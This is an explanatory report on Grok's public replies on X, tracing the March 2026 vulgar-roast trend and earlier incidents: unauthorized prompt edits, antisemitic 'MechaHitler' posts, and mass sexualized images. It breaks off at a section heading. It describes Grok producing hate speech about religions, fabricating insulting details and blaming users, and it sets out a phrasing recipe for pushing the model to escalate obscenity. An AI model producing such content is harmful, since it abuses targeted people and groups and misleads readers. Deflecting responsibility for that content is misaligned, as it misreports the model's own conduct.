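# Vulgar roast requests to Grok and the hate speech that followed on X, March 2026

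## How Grok's public replies on X work

In early March 2026, X users began asking the site's chatbot, Grok, for "extremely vulgar" roasts of public figures. A roast is a comic insult of a named target, and audiences normally take it as a performance. Grok's profane answers about Elon Musk, Benjamin Netanyahu and Keir Starmer went viral. On 8 March, Harris reported for Sky News that similar requests had also produced posts abusing Islam and Hinduism and taunting football clubs over disasters that killed their supporters and players (*Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, 2026). Sky News said that X was urgently investigating. X and xAI, the company that makes Grok, gave Reuters no immediate comment (*X probes offensive posts by xAI’s Grok chatbot, Sky News reports*, 2026).

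All of these were public replies, which Grok's own account posts on X when a user tags it. Anyone who can see the thread can read them, while the same insult in a private chat would have reached only one person.

### The company behind the account

xAI is Musk's AI company. It offers Grok as a separate app and also runs it inside X. By March 2026 a single company owned the chatbot and the social network: SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the rocket company's stock market listing, dates xAI's purchase of X to 28 March 2025 and SpaceX's purchase of xAI to 2 February 2026, about a month before the roasts. Musk already controlled all three, and the filing accounts for both deals as transactions between entities under common control.

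The group that wrote Grok's instructions also ran the site that published its answers. However, under British law the communications regulator, Ofcom, can investigate X but not xAI's own provision of Grok, as the law firm CMS explains in its briefing *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* (2026).

### From a tag to a post

Tagging is newer than Grok itself. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported the option in March 2025. According to Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, xAI opened it to every user of X in early August 2025, with tighter limits for people who did not pay. The sequence runs roughly like this:

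1. A user writes a post that contains "@grok" and a request (documented). The post can open a new thread, but usually it sits in someone else's. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, looked at 169,137 pairs of requests and replies from March to May 2025, and 79.8% of the requests were replies inside existing threads.
2. The model reads its system prompt, the standing instructions from the company that come before each user request (documented, though the exact wording is uncertain). xAI, which now appears as SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, publishes prompts there for its chat assistant and for the account that replies on X.
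3. The model reads the request and at least some of the thread above it (inferred). It may also search public posts and the web, and X's help page describes the model as deciding for itself whether to do so (documented).
4. The model writes an answer (documented). It does this by next-token prediction: it picks a likely next word or piece of a word, then the next, until the text is complete.
5. The answer appears as a post under Grok's name (documented). No person at X or xAI checks it first (inferred).

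In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for a run of antisemitic posts had never appeared in the published history of Grok's system prompts, which the company was then updating by hand. The published text therefore gives a fair idea of the sort of instructions Grok receives, but it doesn't reliably show which prompt was in use on a particular day in March 2026.

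It is safe to infer from how people use Grok that it reads the thread. The most common message to Grok in the six months after tagging began was "is this true?", according to a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, as reported by Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. Some users post only the tag. Grok could not answer such messages sensibly without seeing more of the thread. It is less clear how far up a long thread it reads.

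The absence of human review before posting is also an inference, based mainly on the speed and volume of replies. Bobek and colleagues measured a median of 2.68 minutes between request and reply. Mei and colleagues counted an average of 13,088 replies an hour in the autumn of 2025, or between three and four every second. X's help page mentions human reviewers, but their job is to curate training data. This evidence doesn't rule out an automatic filter that checks replies before they are posted. People do step in after complaints. Posts that Sky News flagged to X disappeared, according to Harris.

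### A private chat and a public reply

Users can start a private chat with Grok from its icon in X's navigation bar or in the separate app. Other users can't see the conversation, but X may pass it to xAI for training unless the user opts out. The user can delete the history, and X promises to clear deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless it has security or legal reasons to keep them. A public reply is visible to anyone who comes across the thread, including the person it insults.

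The request is public as well, which probably matters as much as the answer for a craze like the vulgar roasts. Someone who laughs at a reply can go to the post above it, copy the exact words that produced it and put in another name. In a private chat, the successful wording stays with the person who found it unless they share it. Outsiders have also collected these public exchanges in bulk. *@GrokSet* (2026) is a dataset of 182,707 public threads involving Grok, with 1,098,394 posts, from March to early October 2025. Research on other companies' chatbots has relied heavily on anonymized logs held by those companies.

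Authorship is harder to settle for public replies. A user who gets an obscene joke from a chat and posts it has published it. With a public reply, the user writes only the request, while the company's software writes the insult and the company's account publishes it without the user approving the text. A post from Grok's account, quoted by MyJoyOnline, put the responsibility on users, saying its responses came about "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts".

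That sentence is model output, like the roasts, and not a statement from xAI. Grok's remarks about its own workings are generally unreliable. In March 2025, its replies said that users could continue a public conversation without tagging it again, but when heise online tried this, no second answer had come by the time of writing. Mei and colleagues found cases where Grok's replies said it would follow a user back, which it cannot do. The explanation about vulgar roasts may well be correct as far as it goes, since the users did ask for them, but it leaves out xAI's role in training Grok, setting its system prompt and deciding to post its answers automatically.

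### Unhinged mode

The obscene replies are easy to confuse with the output of Unhinged mode, an optional setting in the Grok app that makes the chatbot profane and insulting. Users of the app turn the mode on themselves and hear its responses. SpaceX lists "Unhinged" Voice Mode among features that may be harsher than its standard offerings, and warns investors that they could produce content people regard as harassing, abusive or discriminatory.

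The account that replies on X does not offer modes such as Unhinged, so a person who tags it can steer it only with the words of the post. It therefore appears to have produced the profanity of March 2026 in its ordinary configuration, in response to explicit requests. That configuration was never meant to be prim, and X's help page advertises an assistant with "a rebellious streak" and a taste for humor. Unlike someone who switches on Unhinged mode, however, a Hindu or Muslim reader who opens a thread on X has not asked for abuse, and the person who typed the request cannot agree to it on the reader's behalf.

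### How often Grok answers and who sees it

*Grok in the Wild* is the most useful study of what normally happens to these replies. Researchers from the University of Washington and Rutgers University published it at ICWSM 2026, an academic conference on the web and social media. From 15 August to 17 November 2025, they collected 500 conversations a day, spread across the day in proportion to Grok's hourly traffic, which yielded 41,735 interactions made up of 142,895 posts. Each interaction included the request and Grok's reply, as well as the post the user was responding to and the post that opened the thread, if they existed.

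Mei and colleagues went back to the replies after 48 hours to collect their views, likes and reposts, because a reply that is a few seconds old has no audience yet. They could retrieve 35,375 of the replies. For most of the missing replies they checked by hand, the user's request was gone too.

They also counted traffic on the whole platform over the same three months. Grok answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it, and 51% of the tagging posts were in English, with Spanish next at 6%. The 62% is hourly counts of replies divided by hourly counts of mentions, so posts that only talked about Grok presumably count as unanswered.

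Harris saw some requests for vulgar comments go unanswered in March 2026 and suggested that xAI might have programmed Grok not to respond to certain terms. That would be a safeguard, meaning any training, instruction or filter that is supposed to stop a model from producing or publishing certain content. Harris could be right, but more than a third of all posts tagging Grok got no reply months earlier, and some of the reasons are mundane. Roboin's *Grok not replying on X* (2026), a troubleshooting guide from a small technology blog, points out that Grok replies from an ordinary X account that does not follow ordinary users and so cannot see posts from protected accounts. Usage limits could also explain some missing replies. A few unanswered requests are therefore weak evidence of a block. Stronger evidence would need something like a comparison of vulgar and polite requests from the same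 accounts, which Harris does not report.

Grok's replies usually have a very small audience. Half had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, three quarters had no likes, and 95.2% had no reposts. The posts that opened the threads had a median of 39,304 views, but users tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours later, so it was typically replying after most readers had left. These users also tended to have far fewer followers than the people who had started the threads. Bobek and colleagues found a higher but still small median of 44 views per reply in their earlier sample.

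For one of Grok's replies to go viral, people have to share it outside its thread by reposting it, quoting it, or putting a screenshot in a new post. Tagging Grok does not spread the reply in this way. People choose which answers are worth showing to others, and obscene abuse of a famous person is an obvious choice.

The mean number of views in the ICWSM sample was 147, about seven times the median, which suggests that a minority of replies had much larger audiences. Grok also wrote an average of 8,499 replies an hour in English during the study, which gave users a large and steady supply of new answers to pick from. If 4.8% of those replies got at least one repost, about 400 an hour were reposted.

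Jokes may also be more visible than most of Grok's replies because users tend to request them sooner. Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9% of the requests in their sample as humor and only 0.4% as harassment. One of their humor examples is a user asking Grok for a roast based on the user's own past posts. Requests for humor came a median of about 16 minutes after the post they concerned, compared with roughly six hours for requests to verify a claim. A roast would therefore tend to appear while people were still reading the thread, although this is inferred from the timing and not from data on how many people saw the jokes.

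Both samples predate the vulgar roasts, and both describe ordinary replies much better than the rare reply that spreads widely. The view count on Grok's own post is at best a minimum for the audience of such a reply, because it leaves out people who saw only a screenshot. Deleting the post does not remove the screenshots.

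## Earlier incidents and the promotion of vulgar roasts, 2023 to February 2026

xAI sold Grok partly on its willingness to insult people, and by late 2025 Musk was explaining on a podcast how to get a really vulgar roast out of it. During 2025 the account that replies on X also failed several times in full view of its users. xAI traced the worst of these failures, in July, to instructions that made Grok copy the tone of the people it was answering.

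### Roasts as a selling point

xAI announced Grok in November 2023. The headline of Fortune's *Meet Grok* (2023) repeated the company's promise of "a bit of wit and a rebellious streak", and the company told people who hate humor not to use it. Before the release Musk asked Grok for a cocaine recipe, and it replied with a sarcastic show of going along with the request.

Within weeks, Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI company Perplexity, asked Grok to roast Musk, its creator. X's premium subscribers had just got access to the chatbot. The reply, quoted at length in The Independent's *Elon Musk's own AI assistant Grok roasts him*, called Musk a "giant man-child" and a "delicate little flower" who had turned Twitter into a dumpster fire. The quoted passages are rude but not obscene, and Srinivas had not asked for anything stronger than a roast. Most of the jokes are about Musk's companies and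 public behavior. Users could not yet tag Grok on X, so the exchange presumably spread because someone shared it. It probably did xAI no harm, since it suggested that Grok would not protect its owner.

Musk's own demonstration a year later, on episode 2223 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, went less well. The video listing *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* (2024) dates the episode to 4 November 2024. According to EssentiallySports, a sports news site, Musk wanted Grok to "roast somebody", and Rogan suggested transgender women who compete in women's swimming. Musk twice had Grok make the jokes "more vulgar" while Rogan read them out. Some of the jokes worked and some didn't. Rogan complained that Grok was "going woke" and defending the people it was meant to mock, and Musk conceded that it needed a little work.

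The target in this exchange was a group of people, not an individual. Both men treated Grok's reluctance as a fault in the comedy, and neither seems to have considered that it might be a safeguard. Musk then said that Grok was supposed to fulfill any legal request. That rule would allow much abuse of religious and other groups, because such abuse is often legal in the United States, though the same words can be a crime in other countries where people read X. It is unclear whether xAI changed Grok because of this conversation.

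CoinGape's *Grok AI Roasts Boss Elon Musk in New "Unhinged Fun Mode"* (2024) reported a mode of that name in March 2024, but the version that became well known was a voice setting for the Grok 3 model in February 2025. AIN's *xAI releses an 'unhinged' voice mode for Grok 3* (2025) lists it among several personalities offered to premium subscribers. The AI researcher Riley Goodside posted a video in which Grok screamed, insulted the user and ended the conversation. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) cites a description of the mode as deliberately objectionable and offensive. Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan and Elon Musk start off JRE episode having a laugh* recounts how Musk and Rogan tried it on another episode in early 2025.

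### Musk's recipe for an "epic vulgar roast"

Musk gave the advice that most resembles the requests of March 2026 in a third appearance on Rogan's show. Many people saw it as a short clip, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* quotes without naming the interview. The words match Speak's *#2404*, an automatic transcript of episode 2404, where the advice begins at about one hour and eleven minutes. Smart (2025), in *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*, dates the appearance to 31 October 2025 and reports nearly two million views within 24 hours.

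Rogan had told Musk about the comedian Ron White, who was alarmed at how quickly a chatbot improved a joke he had been working on for a month. Musk answered that people could get laughs at a party by asking Grok for a vulgar roast of someone. They could also point a phone camera at a guest and ask for a roast based on the guest's appearance. After the first roast, Musk recommended telling Grok to make it even more vulgar and use "forbidden words", and repeating this until the result was shocking.

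Musk brought up Unhinged mode only after this, when he asked whether Rogan had tried it. The recipe is a set of phrases, and Musk didn't describe it as depending on a setting in the app. Anyone could therefore try the same wording on the Grok account that replies on X, which has no modes. The account DogeDesigner blurred the distinction between the recipe and the mode when it posted the clip on 26 December 2025 and recommended trying Unhinged mode. IBTimes UK's article is also mostly about the mode, and mentions its 18+ label. The article attributes the remark about "never-ending exponential improvement" to Musk, but the transcript attributes it to Rogan.

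The clip was already popular well before the December post. WIRED's Manisha Krishnan saw it and tested the idea on colleagues at the office. *The Worst Type of "Prompt & Pray" Use Case*, in the newsletter thinkingaides, reproduces WIRED's Thanksgiving post about the experiment and describes the accompanying screenshots. In one, Grok compared someone's bangs to hair from another part of the body. In another, it invented a detail about a person's clothes, mocking them for wearing corduroy when they were not. This second-hand account of an informal test is little evidence of how often Grok's roasts fail. Krishnan's colleagues could see that the corduroy was imaginary, but people who come across a roast of a stranger online often cannot check such details.

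thinkingaides also objects to the whole idea of handing insults over to a machine. Someone who wants to be cruel can have Grok say it and then blame Grok when nobody laughs. A human comic who gets it wrong has to face the room. The objection has some force at a party, although everyone there can see who is holding the phone.

The recordings show that Musk, the owner of the company, publicly recommended this kind of request and pushing it further, but they don't establish where the users of March 2026 got the idea. His advice is a plausible source, given its wording and the size of his audience. But people had been asking Grok for roasts since 2023, and the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected in the spring of 2025, months before the interview, already included one. "Vulgar" is also a fairly obvious word to try.

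### The prompt changes of February and May 2025

The other history concerns what happens when something goes wrong with an account that answers thousands of people an hour in public.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction that stopped Grok from using sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed the instruction on a former OpenAI employee. xAI reversed the change.

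For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered people who had tagged it about unrelated subjects with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim popular on the far right that white South Africans are being exterminated. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes examples from WIRED in which users had asked about subjects such as HBO Max's name change and Medicaid cuts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt for Grok's reply account on X without authorization, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

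The users had not provoked these replies. One edit to the standing instructions changed Grok's replies in threads across the site, whatever people had asked. The July failure was different because the posts in a thread helped determine Grok's reply.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users should notice a difference. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" by the following Tuesday. The name comes from a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and the account later called its use of the name "pure satire" in a reply.

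One widely seen thread began with a screenshot of a woman. Grok claimed to identify her, tagged an X account, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods. In other replies, it made insinuations about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with such people, Grok named Hitler. Many of the posts later disappeared.

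xAI published an explanation on 12 July. It did so through Grok's own account, which is confusing, because most of what that account posts is model output. This was a statement from the company, with an apology. Willison (2025) reproduced the technical part of it.

The company said that it had run "ablations", experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem goes away. These led it to three instructions:

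- Grok should be blunt, even if politically correct readers take offense.
- Grok should pick up the "tone, context and language" of the post and answer in kind.
- Grok should reply as a human would, keep the post engaging and avoid repeating information from the original post.

A customer service bot might have something like the second instruction, so that it answers a worried customer gently and a Spanish speaker in Spanish. On X, the instruction was a problem because the surrounding posts can be about anything, and some of them are hateful. Grok reads at least some of the thread before it answers, so an abusive thread supplies the subject of the reply, and under this instruction Grok was also meant to match the thread's style.

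According to xAI, Grok then put following earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. The instructions made it "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. The demand for engaging replies made this worse, because Grok sometimes set aside what xAI calls its core values to hold the user's interest.

Such a thread could plausibly deteriorate if someone posts an insult about a religious group, a second person tags Grok to ask what it thinks, and Grok answers in the same tone. When a third person tags Grok, the thread contains more hateful text for it to match, including its own reply. xAI's statement doesn't describe this loop, but it follows from the company's explanation if Grok can read its own earlier replies.

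xAI had access to the system and says it tested the instructions, but nobody outside the company could properly check its explanation. As the previous section noted, at least one of the three lines had never appeared in the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI also had an obvious reason to prefer a cause it could simply remove. It blamed an update, made late on 7 July, to code that fed instructions to the account, and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That would separate the posts from the improvement Musk had announced three days earlier.

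Another line in the published prompt may also have contributed. xAI had added it over the same weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The company removed the line on 8 July, but it is not one of the three that xAI later blamed. Both sets of instructions encourage similar behavior, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. Grok's training still matters even if xAI is right about what set off the posts, because an instruction about tone can bring out only what the model is already able to write.

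Some observers doubted that this was another technical accident. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, a commentary written as the episode unfolded, called it the third in an escalating series and quipped that three times is "enemy action". The repetition is weak evidence of intent but better evidence of incompetence, because xAI had promised checks on exactly this part of the system in May, and less than two months later faulty instructions reached the public account again.

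xAI's repair had several parts. The company deleted offending posts and, on the afternoon of 8 July, switched off the account's replies, about 16 hours after the update. It then removed the old code containing the three instructions, reorganized the surrounding system and promised to publish the new prompt. It also said that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. That sounds like an automatic filter on finished replies, though the statement didn't explain how it worked or what it would count as hate speech.

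By the summer of 2025, xAI had publicly described one way users could get Grok to write hateful posts without changing its settings, and had removed the lines it blamed. Grok still read what strangers wrote and replied publicly. Over the next few months, Mei and colleagues found, millions of people called on Grok each week.

### Turkey and Poland

The July posts were not all antisemitic. Grok also produced obscene insults about politicians, and two governments reacted on 9 July.

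A court in Ankara ordered a block on some Grok posts after Turkish authorities said the chatbot had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkish media described vulgar replies to users' questions, including some about Erdoğan's late mother and about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and the Ankara prosecutor opened an investigation. The block was the country's first court-ordered one on content from an AI tool, but people in Turkey could still use Grok.

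Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the government would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's offensive comments about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Grok had written expletive-filled replies about Tusk to users who asked about Polish politics. The Commission enforces the European Union's rules for very large online platforms, so the complaint was about how a company ran its service and did not depend on a special law protecting a head of state.

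These cases resemble the roasts of March 2026 more than the "MechaHitler" posts do, because Grok answered users with profanity about national leaders. The users in July had not necessarily asked for a performance, whereas someone who requests an "extremely vulgar" roast has, and may well regard the result as a joke that everyone understands. The Turkish authorities were concerned with the insult itself, so calling it a joke would not obviously have helped.

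### The image requests of January 2026

The clearest figures on how fast a Grok craze can grow are for altered pictures. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok's account to alter real photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. Grok posted the altered images publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

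For their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X, to count the images Grok made before and after Musk's posts. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before the posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

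These totals cover every image that Grok posted, including harmless ones. To estimate how many were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content. People then checked a selection by hand. The reporters estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women, and they call this estimate conservative.

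The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, used a different method and estimated a higher total of just over three million sexualized images. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualized, using a broader definition that included men and children as well as women. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over its research on X, and appealing to public outrage is part of its work, but the newspaper's separate analysis leaves little doubt about the scale.

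Musk's posts probably contributed to the fourteenfold increase, but two nine-day totals can't separate their effect from other causes. At the very least, the posts signaled that X's owner found the trend funny. Conger and colleagues write that interest exploded on the day of the posts, though the requests had started before then. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily links the flood to the recent rollout of a feature that let people edit images on X with a short text request. If that feature became available partway through the earlier nine days, the low starting figure partly reflects a time when the edits were harder to make. More people would also have learned what Grok could do from news coverage and the anger of victims.

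On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, which may or may not have caused the record. Meanwhile, authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations.

On 8 January the company limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it said that nobody would be able to use the account to create pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. After that, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

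Neither change applied to Grok's separate app or website. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after the new curbs, and Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes it making such pictures even after the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent or would feel humiliated. But the public account was no longer producing them in large numbers, so X could evidently curb a particular kind of request there when it chose to. The January restrictions covered images and set no new limit on what Grok could write about a person or a religion.

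## The roasts of Musk, Netanyahu and Starmer, early March 2026

After X restricted Grok's pictures in January, the next craze on the account needed only text. The available reports date its start only to about the first week of March 2026. Those from the weekend of 7 and 8 March put it a few days earlier, without naming a day. On the Sunday, Harris described a trend "growing in recent days", which is more about its growth than its start. Elliott, in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, called the trend new, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* also dated the posts to "recent days".

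### Who started it

None of these articles names a first user, and it may not matter who it was, since the wording was not new. In November 2024, after the former German chancellor Angela Merkel called Musk's space business a "huge concern", Musk posted Grok's answer to a request to roast her and "be as vulgar as possible", according to Brussels Signal's *EU vs X* (2024). A year later he recommended much the same request on Joe Rogan's podcast. TechRadar writes that users "discovered" a style of prompting that could push Grok into offensive content, but Musk had already publicised it.

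Unlike the later requests, the Merkel request told Grok which joke to make, a comparison between Merkel and a merkin (a hairpiece for the genitals). A request for an "extremely vulgar" roast of a named person leaves Grok to choose what to mock the person for, so anyone can reuse it by changing the name.

Tracing the craze properly would require searching X for the phrase, putting the requests in chronological order and following the reposts. Nobody seems to have published such a search, so it is impossible to tell whether the users of March 2026 were copying Musk, copying each other or simply asking for the rudest thing they could think of.

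The requests soon appeared in other languages. On 10 March a user asked in German for a vulgar roast of the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, according to Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026). The Swiss news site watson.ch called such roasts the "latest gimmick" of X users, according to a translated passage in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1437*.

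An earlier case in Mexico also involved insults from Grok, but it probably belongs in a different category because the headlines describe a quarrel rather than a requested roast. OECD's *AI System Grok on X Generates Insults Against Mexican Ex-President's Son* (2026) collects news items from January about a son of former president Andrés Manuel López Obrador. The son argued with Grok and demanded that X apologize for its insults.

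### The three replies

In early March, users asked Grok for "extremely vulgar" or "no-holds-barred" language, and its best-known answers were about Musk, Netanyahu and Starmer. All three men were in the news. Starmer's government had threatened to ban X two months earlier over the sexualized images, and Netanyahu's government had just joined the United States in attacking Iran. Musk owned X and was advertising a new version of Grok.

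It is hard to say how many people saw the replies. They went viral, but that can mean anything from tens of thousands of views to tens of millions. In the British coverage of 8 March, Harris and Elliott give no view counts for any of Grok's posts. Their articles are about the abuse of religions and football clubs, and neither mentions the roasts of the three men. Neither offers evidence that the people who requested that abuse had seen the famous roasts first, so the articles don't establish whether the roasts prompted the requests.

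Roasts like these can contain three kinds of material, which call for different defenses:

- **Obscenity.** Grok's comparison of Merkel to a merkin is an example. It is insulting, but there is nothing in it to check.
- **Political opinion.** This is a judgment about how someone uses power, and it doesn't need a single rude word. OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026) quotes a post by the Indian satirist Prateek Sharma, who mocks Prime Minister Narendra Modi: "Elect a clown, expect a circus."
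- **Factual accusation.** This is a statement that a person did some particular thing. It is true or false however crudely Grok puts it.

The Netanyahu reply mixed swearing, politics and accusations. Readers can dismiss the swearing as part of the act and accept or reject the politics, but they may laugh at an accusation and also come away believing it. A human comic's accusations can have the same effect, but the audience knows that the comic is not also a reference service. X users ask Grok throughout the day whether things are true, and it answers them from the same account that posts the roasts.

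The material is not always easy to sort. "War criminal", for instance, is both a common political insult and a serious legal claim. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu in November 2024, which supports saying that he is accused of war crimes, but not that a court has convicted him. A careful answer would make that distinction, but a user who asks for an unrestrained insult is more or less telling Grok to ignore it.

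That label also appears in a rumor that predates the vulgar roasts by two months but is easy to confuse with them. On 1 January 2026, a post on X alleged that Musk had paused Grok because it kept insulting Donald Trump and calling Netanyahu a war criminal. IBTimes UK's *Did Elon Musk Pause Grok AI After It Labels Trump A 'Pedophile'* reported that the post gained hundreds of thousands of impressions within hours. The article gives dates only for an earlier suspension, around 11 and 12 August 2025, after Grok had posted about genocide in Gaza. Musk dismissed that suspension as a platform error.

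### The Grok 4.20 beta

xAI was releasing a new model at about the same time, so it is natural to suspect that the model was responsible. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported on 2 March that the company had begun rolling out the first beta, or test version, of Grok 4.20. Musk had been promoting it since at least 17 February, the date on a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. The post called the model "BASED", internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions.

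Musk and xAI promoted Grok as blunt. Musk shared screenshots of several chatbots being asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered "No", ChatGPT's short answer was "yes", Claude eventually also answered yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. In another comparison, the chatbots were asked for a yes or no on whether Trump is racist. Grok answered "No", and the other three did not give one-word answers. An xAI spokesperson told Miller that rival models had been "lobotomized by the woke mind virus" and that Grok's answers were unfiltered and based on evidence.

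A company that sells a model this way may well have made it more likely to swear at people. But no one appears to have shown that Grok 4.20 wrote the roasts. Miller doesn't mention them, and neither Harris nor Elliott says which version of Grok produced the posts they describe. The beta's release to some users also doesn't establish which model was running the account that replies on X.

Grok was already posting obscenities about politicians in 2024 and 2025, so the new model, Grok 4.20, isn't needed to explain the replies. It could still have made such replies more frequent or more extreme. To find out, a tester would have to send identical requests to the old and new models many times and compare the results. Both models would need the same system prompt, because changes to it have altered Grok's behavior before. xAI could answer the simpler question of which model was in use by disclosing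 it.

### "Only Grok speaks the truth"

Musk's best-known remark from that weekend was a post that began "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe." Reports differ on when he wrote it. Greenberg, in *Grok Generating Vulgar Posts and Targeting UK Football in New Trend*, says Sunday, which would be 8 March. But Harris, in an article published at 14:40 that Sunday, says Musk posted it "yesterday", and an essay on the website Nspirement also dates it to 7 March, so Saturday 7 March is the right date. Greenberg, who relied on the Sky News investigation, most likely took the day from Harris's article.

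Musk posted this before Sky News published its findings, so he wasn't responding to them. He could have been responding to the viral roasts, but he didn't mention them. Most of the coverage left out the post's third and final sentence, "Only truth understands the universe."

He had also said nearly the same thing in March 2025, when he wrote that "rigorous adherence to truth" was the only way to build safe AI and to understand the universe, as IBTimes' *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk For 'Exaggerated' Comments* (2025) reported. He was sharing a colleague's appeal for engineers to work on Grok. A year later he was campaigning against rival chatbots. The post of 7 March looks more like another advertisement in that campaign than a considered defense of the roasts, although anyone who had just read one could reasonably have taken the post as an endorsement.

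Taken literally, the slogan would be awkward for Musk, because Grok had just insulted him in public. The same difficulty came up in 2025, when Grok called the earlier version of the claim exaggerated. In *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published another Grok answer, which described Musk as having "a casual disregard for vetting" what he shares. Marcus was enjoying the joke at Musk's expense, but the answer is no better as evidence about Musk's habits than the slogan is as evidence about Grok. Either might be correct, but both need to be checked.

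### Satire and insults written to order

There is a good case for taking no action against the three roasts. People have long mocked their rulers obscenely, and many legal systems protect this mockery. In 1988 the US Supreme Court sided with *Hustler* magazine over a parody advertisement that portrayed the preacher Jerry Falwell recalling drunken incest with his mother. The jury had found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement for fact. On that reasoning, the coarsest parts of a roast may be the easiest to defend, because readers are the least likely to believe them.

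Governments also tend to complain about taste when they object to criticism. In March 2026, X told Sharma, who writes as Dr Nimo Yadav, that the Indian authorities wanted his account blocked. A government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that his posts showed Modi in "bad taste". The court later directed X to restore the account. Platforms in India have three hours to obey blocking orders, and the technology lawyer Akash Karmakar told OPB that the chance of a court stepping in that quickly is zero. A rule against vulgar jokes about politicians would give officials everywhere another reason to demand that X block accounts.

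The roasts are also easier to defend because Musk, Netanyahu and Starmer all had power and a large audience, and could answer an insult or ignore it. This part of the defense applies only to people in a similar position, so it doesn't justify the same sort of joke about a private person.

The fact that Grok insulted its own owner is the most appealing part of the case, and in my view the weakest.

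The roast of Musk shows that xAI had not put him off limits for jokes. But, as with the 2023 roast, it is good publicity for an owner to laugh at himself. Grok's answers to serious questions are a better test of its independence from Musk, and its record there is poorer. According to Nspirement, within a week of Grok 4's release in 2025, researchers found the model looking up Musk's views before it answered questions about geopolitics.

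A further objection to Musk's slogan is that Grok insults whoever the user asks it to insult. It did so for the owner of X, the prime minister of Israel and the prime minister of Britain, and it would presumably have been equally savage about anyone else. The roasts therefore can't show that their targets deserve them. A roast would count as evidence only if Grok held back when the facts favoured the target, but users who request a roast are asking it not to hold back.

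Nspirement questions the claim that a less restricted model is more truthful. Removing restrictions lets a model say more, but it doesn't improve the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. The site is not a strong source on AI, but the argument doesn't depend on its authority. Musk is right to worry that a filter can suppress true statements, but removing it also lets false ones through.

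Satire doesn't usually have to meet this standard, because readers take it as the writer's opinion. Sharma's line about the clown and the circus is his own view of Modi, and he went to court over it. Grok will write the opposite joke for the next person who asks. A roast can still express the sincere opinion of the user who picked the target, but that opinion is mostly in the request. Grok supplies the details, and the user may not know whether they are true.

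Vulgarity can also make other material look harmless. Sahana Udupa, a researcher who discussed Grok with the German broadcaster DW after the July 2025 posts, spoke of hateful extremist content appearing under the guise of "fun" vulgarity, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *When Elon Musk's Chatbot Goes Full Nazi* (2025). The three roasts are a poor example, since they targeted individual public figures, but the same wording works just as well with the name of a religion.

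## The posts about religions and football disasters, by 8 March 2026

By the weekend of 7 and 8 March, some users had replaced the politicians in their requests with religions and football clubs, and Grok answered at least some of them in the same obscene style. The football posts are fairly well documented because two famous clubs complained and reporters quoted parts of the requests. The evidence for the abuse of religions comes almost entirely from a few lines of Sky News reporting.

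### The Sky News analysis

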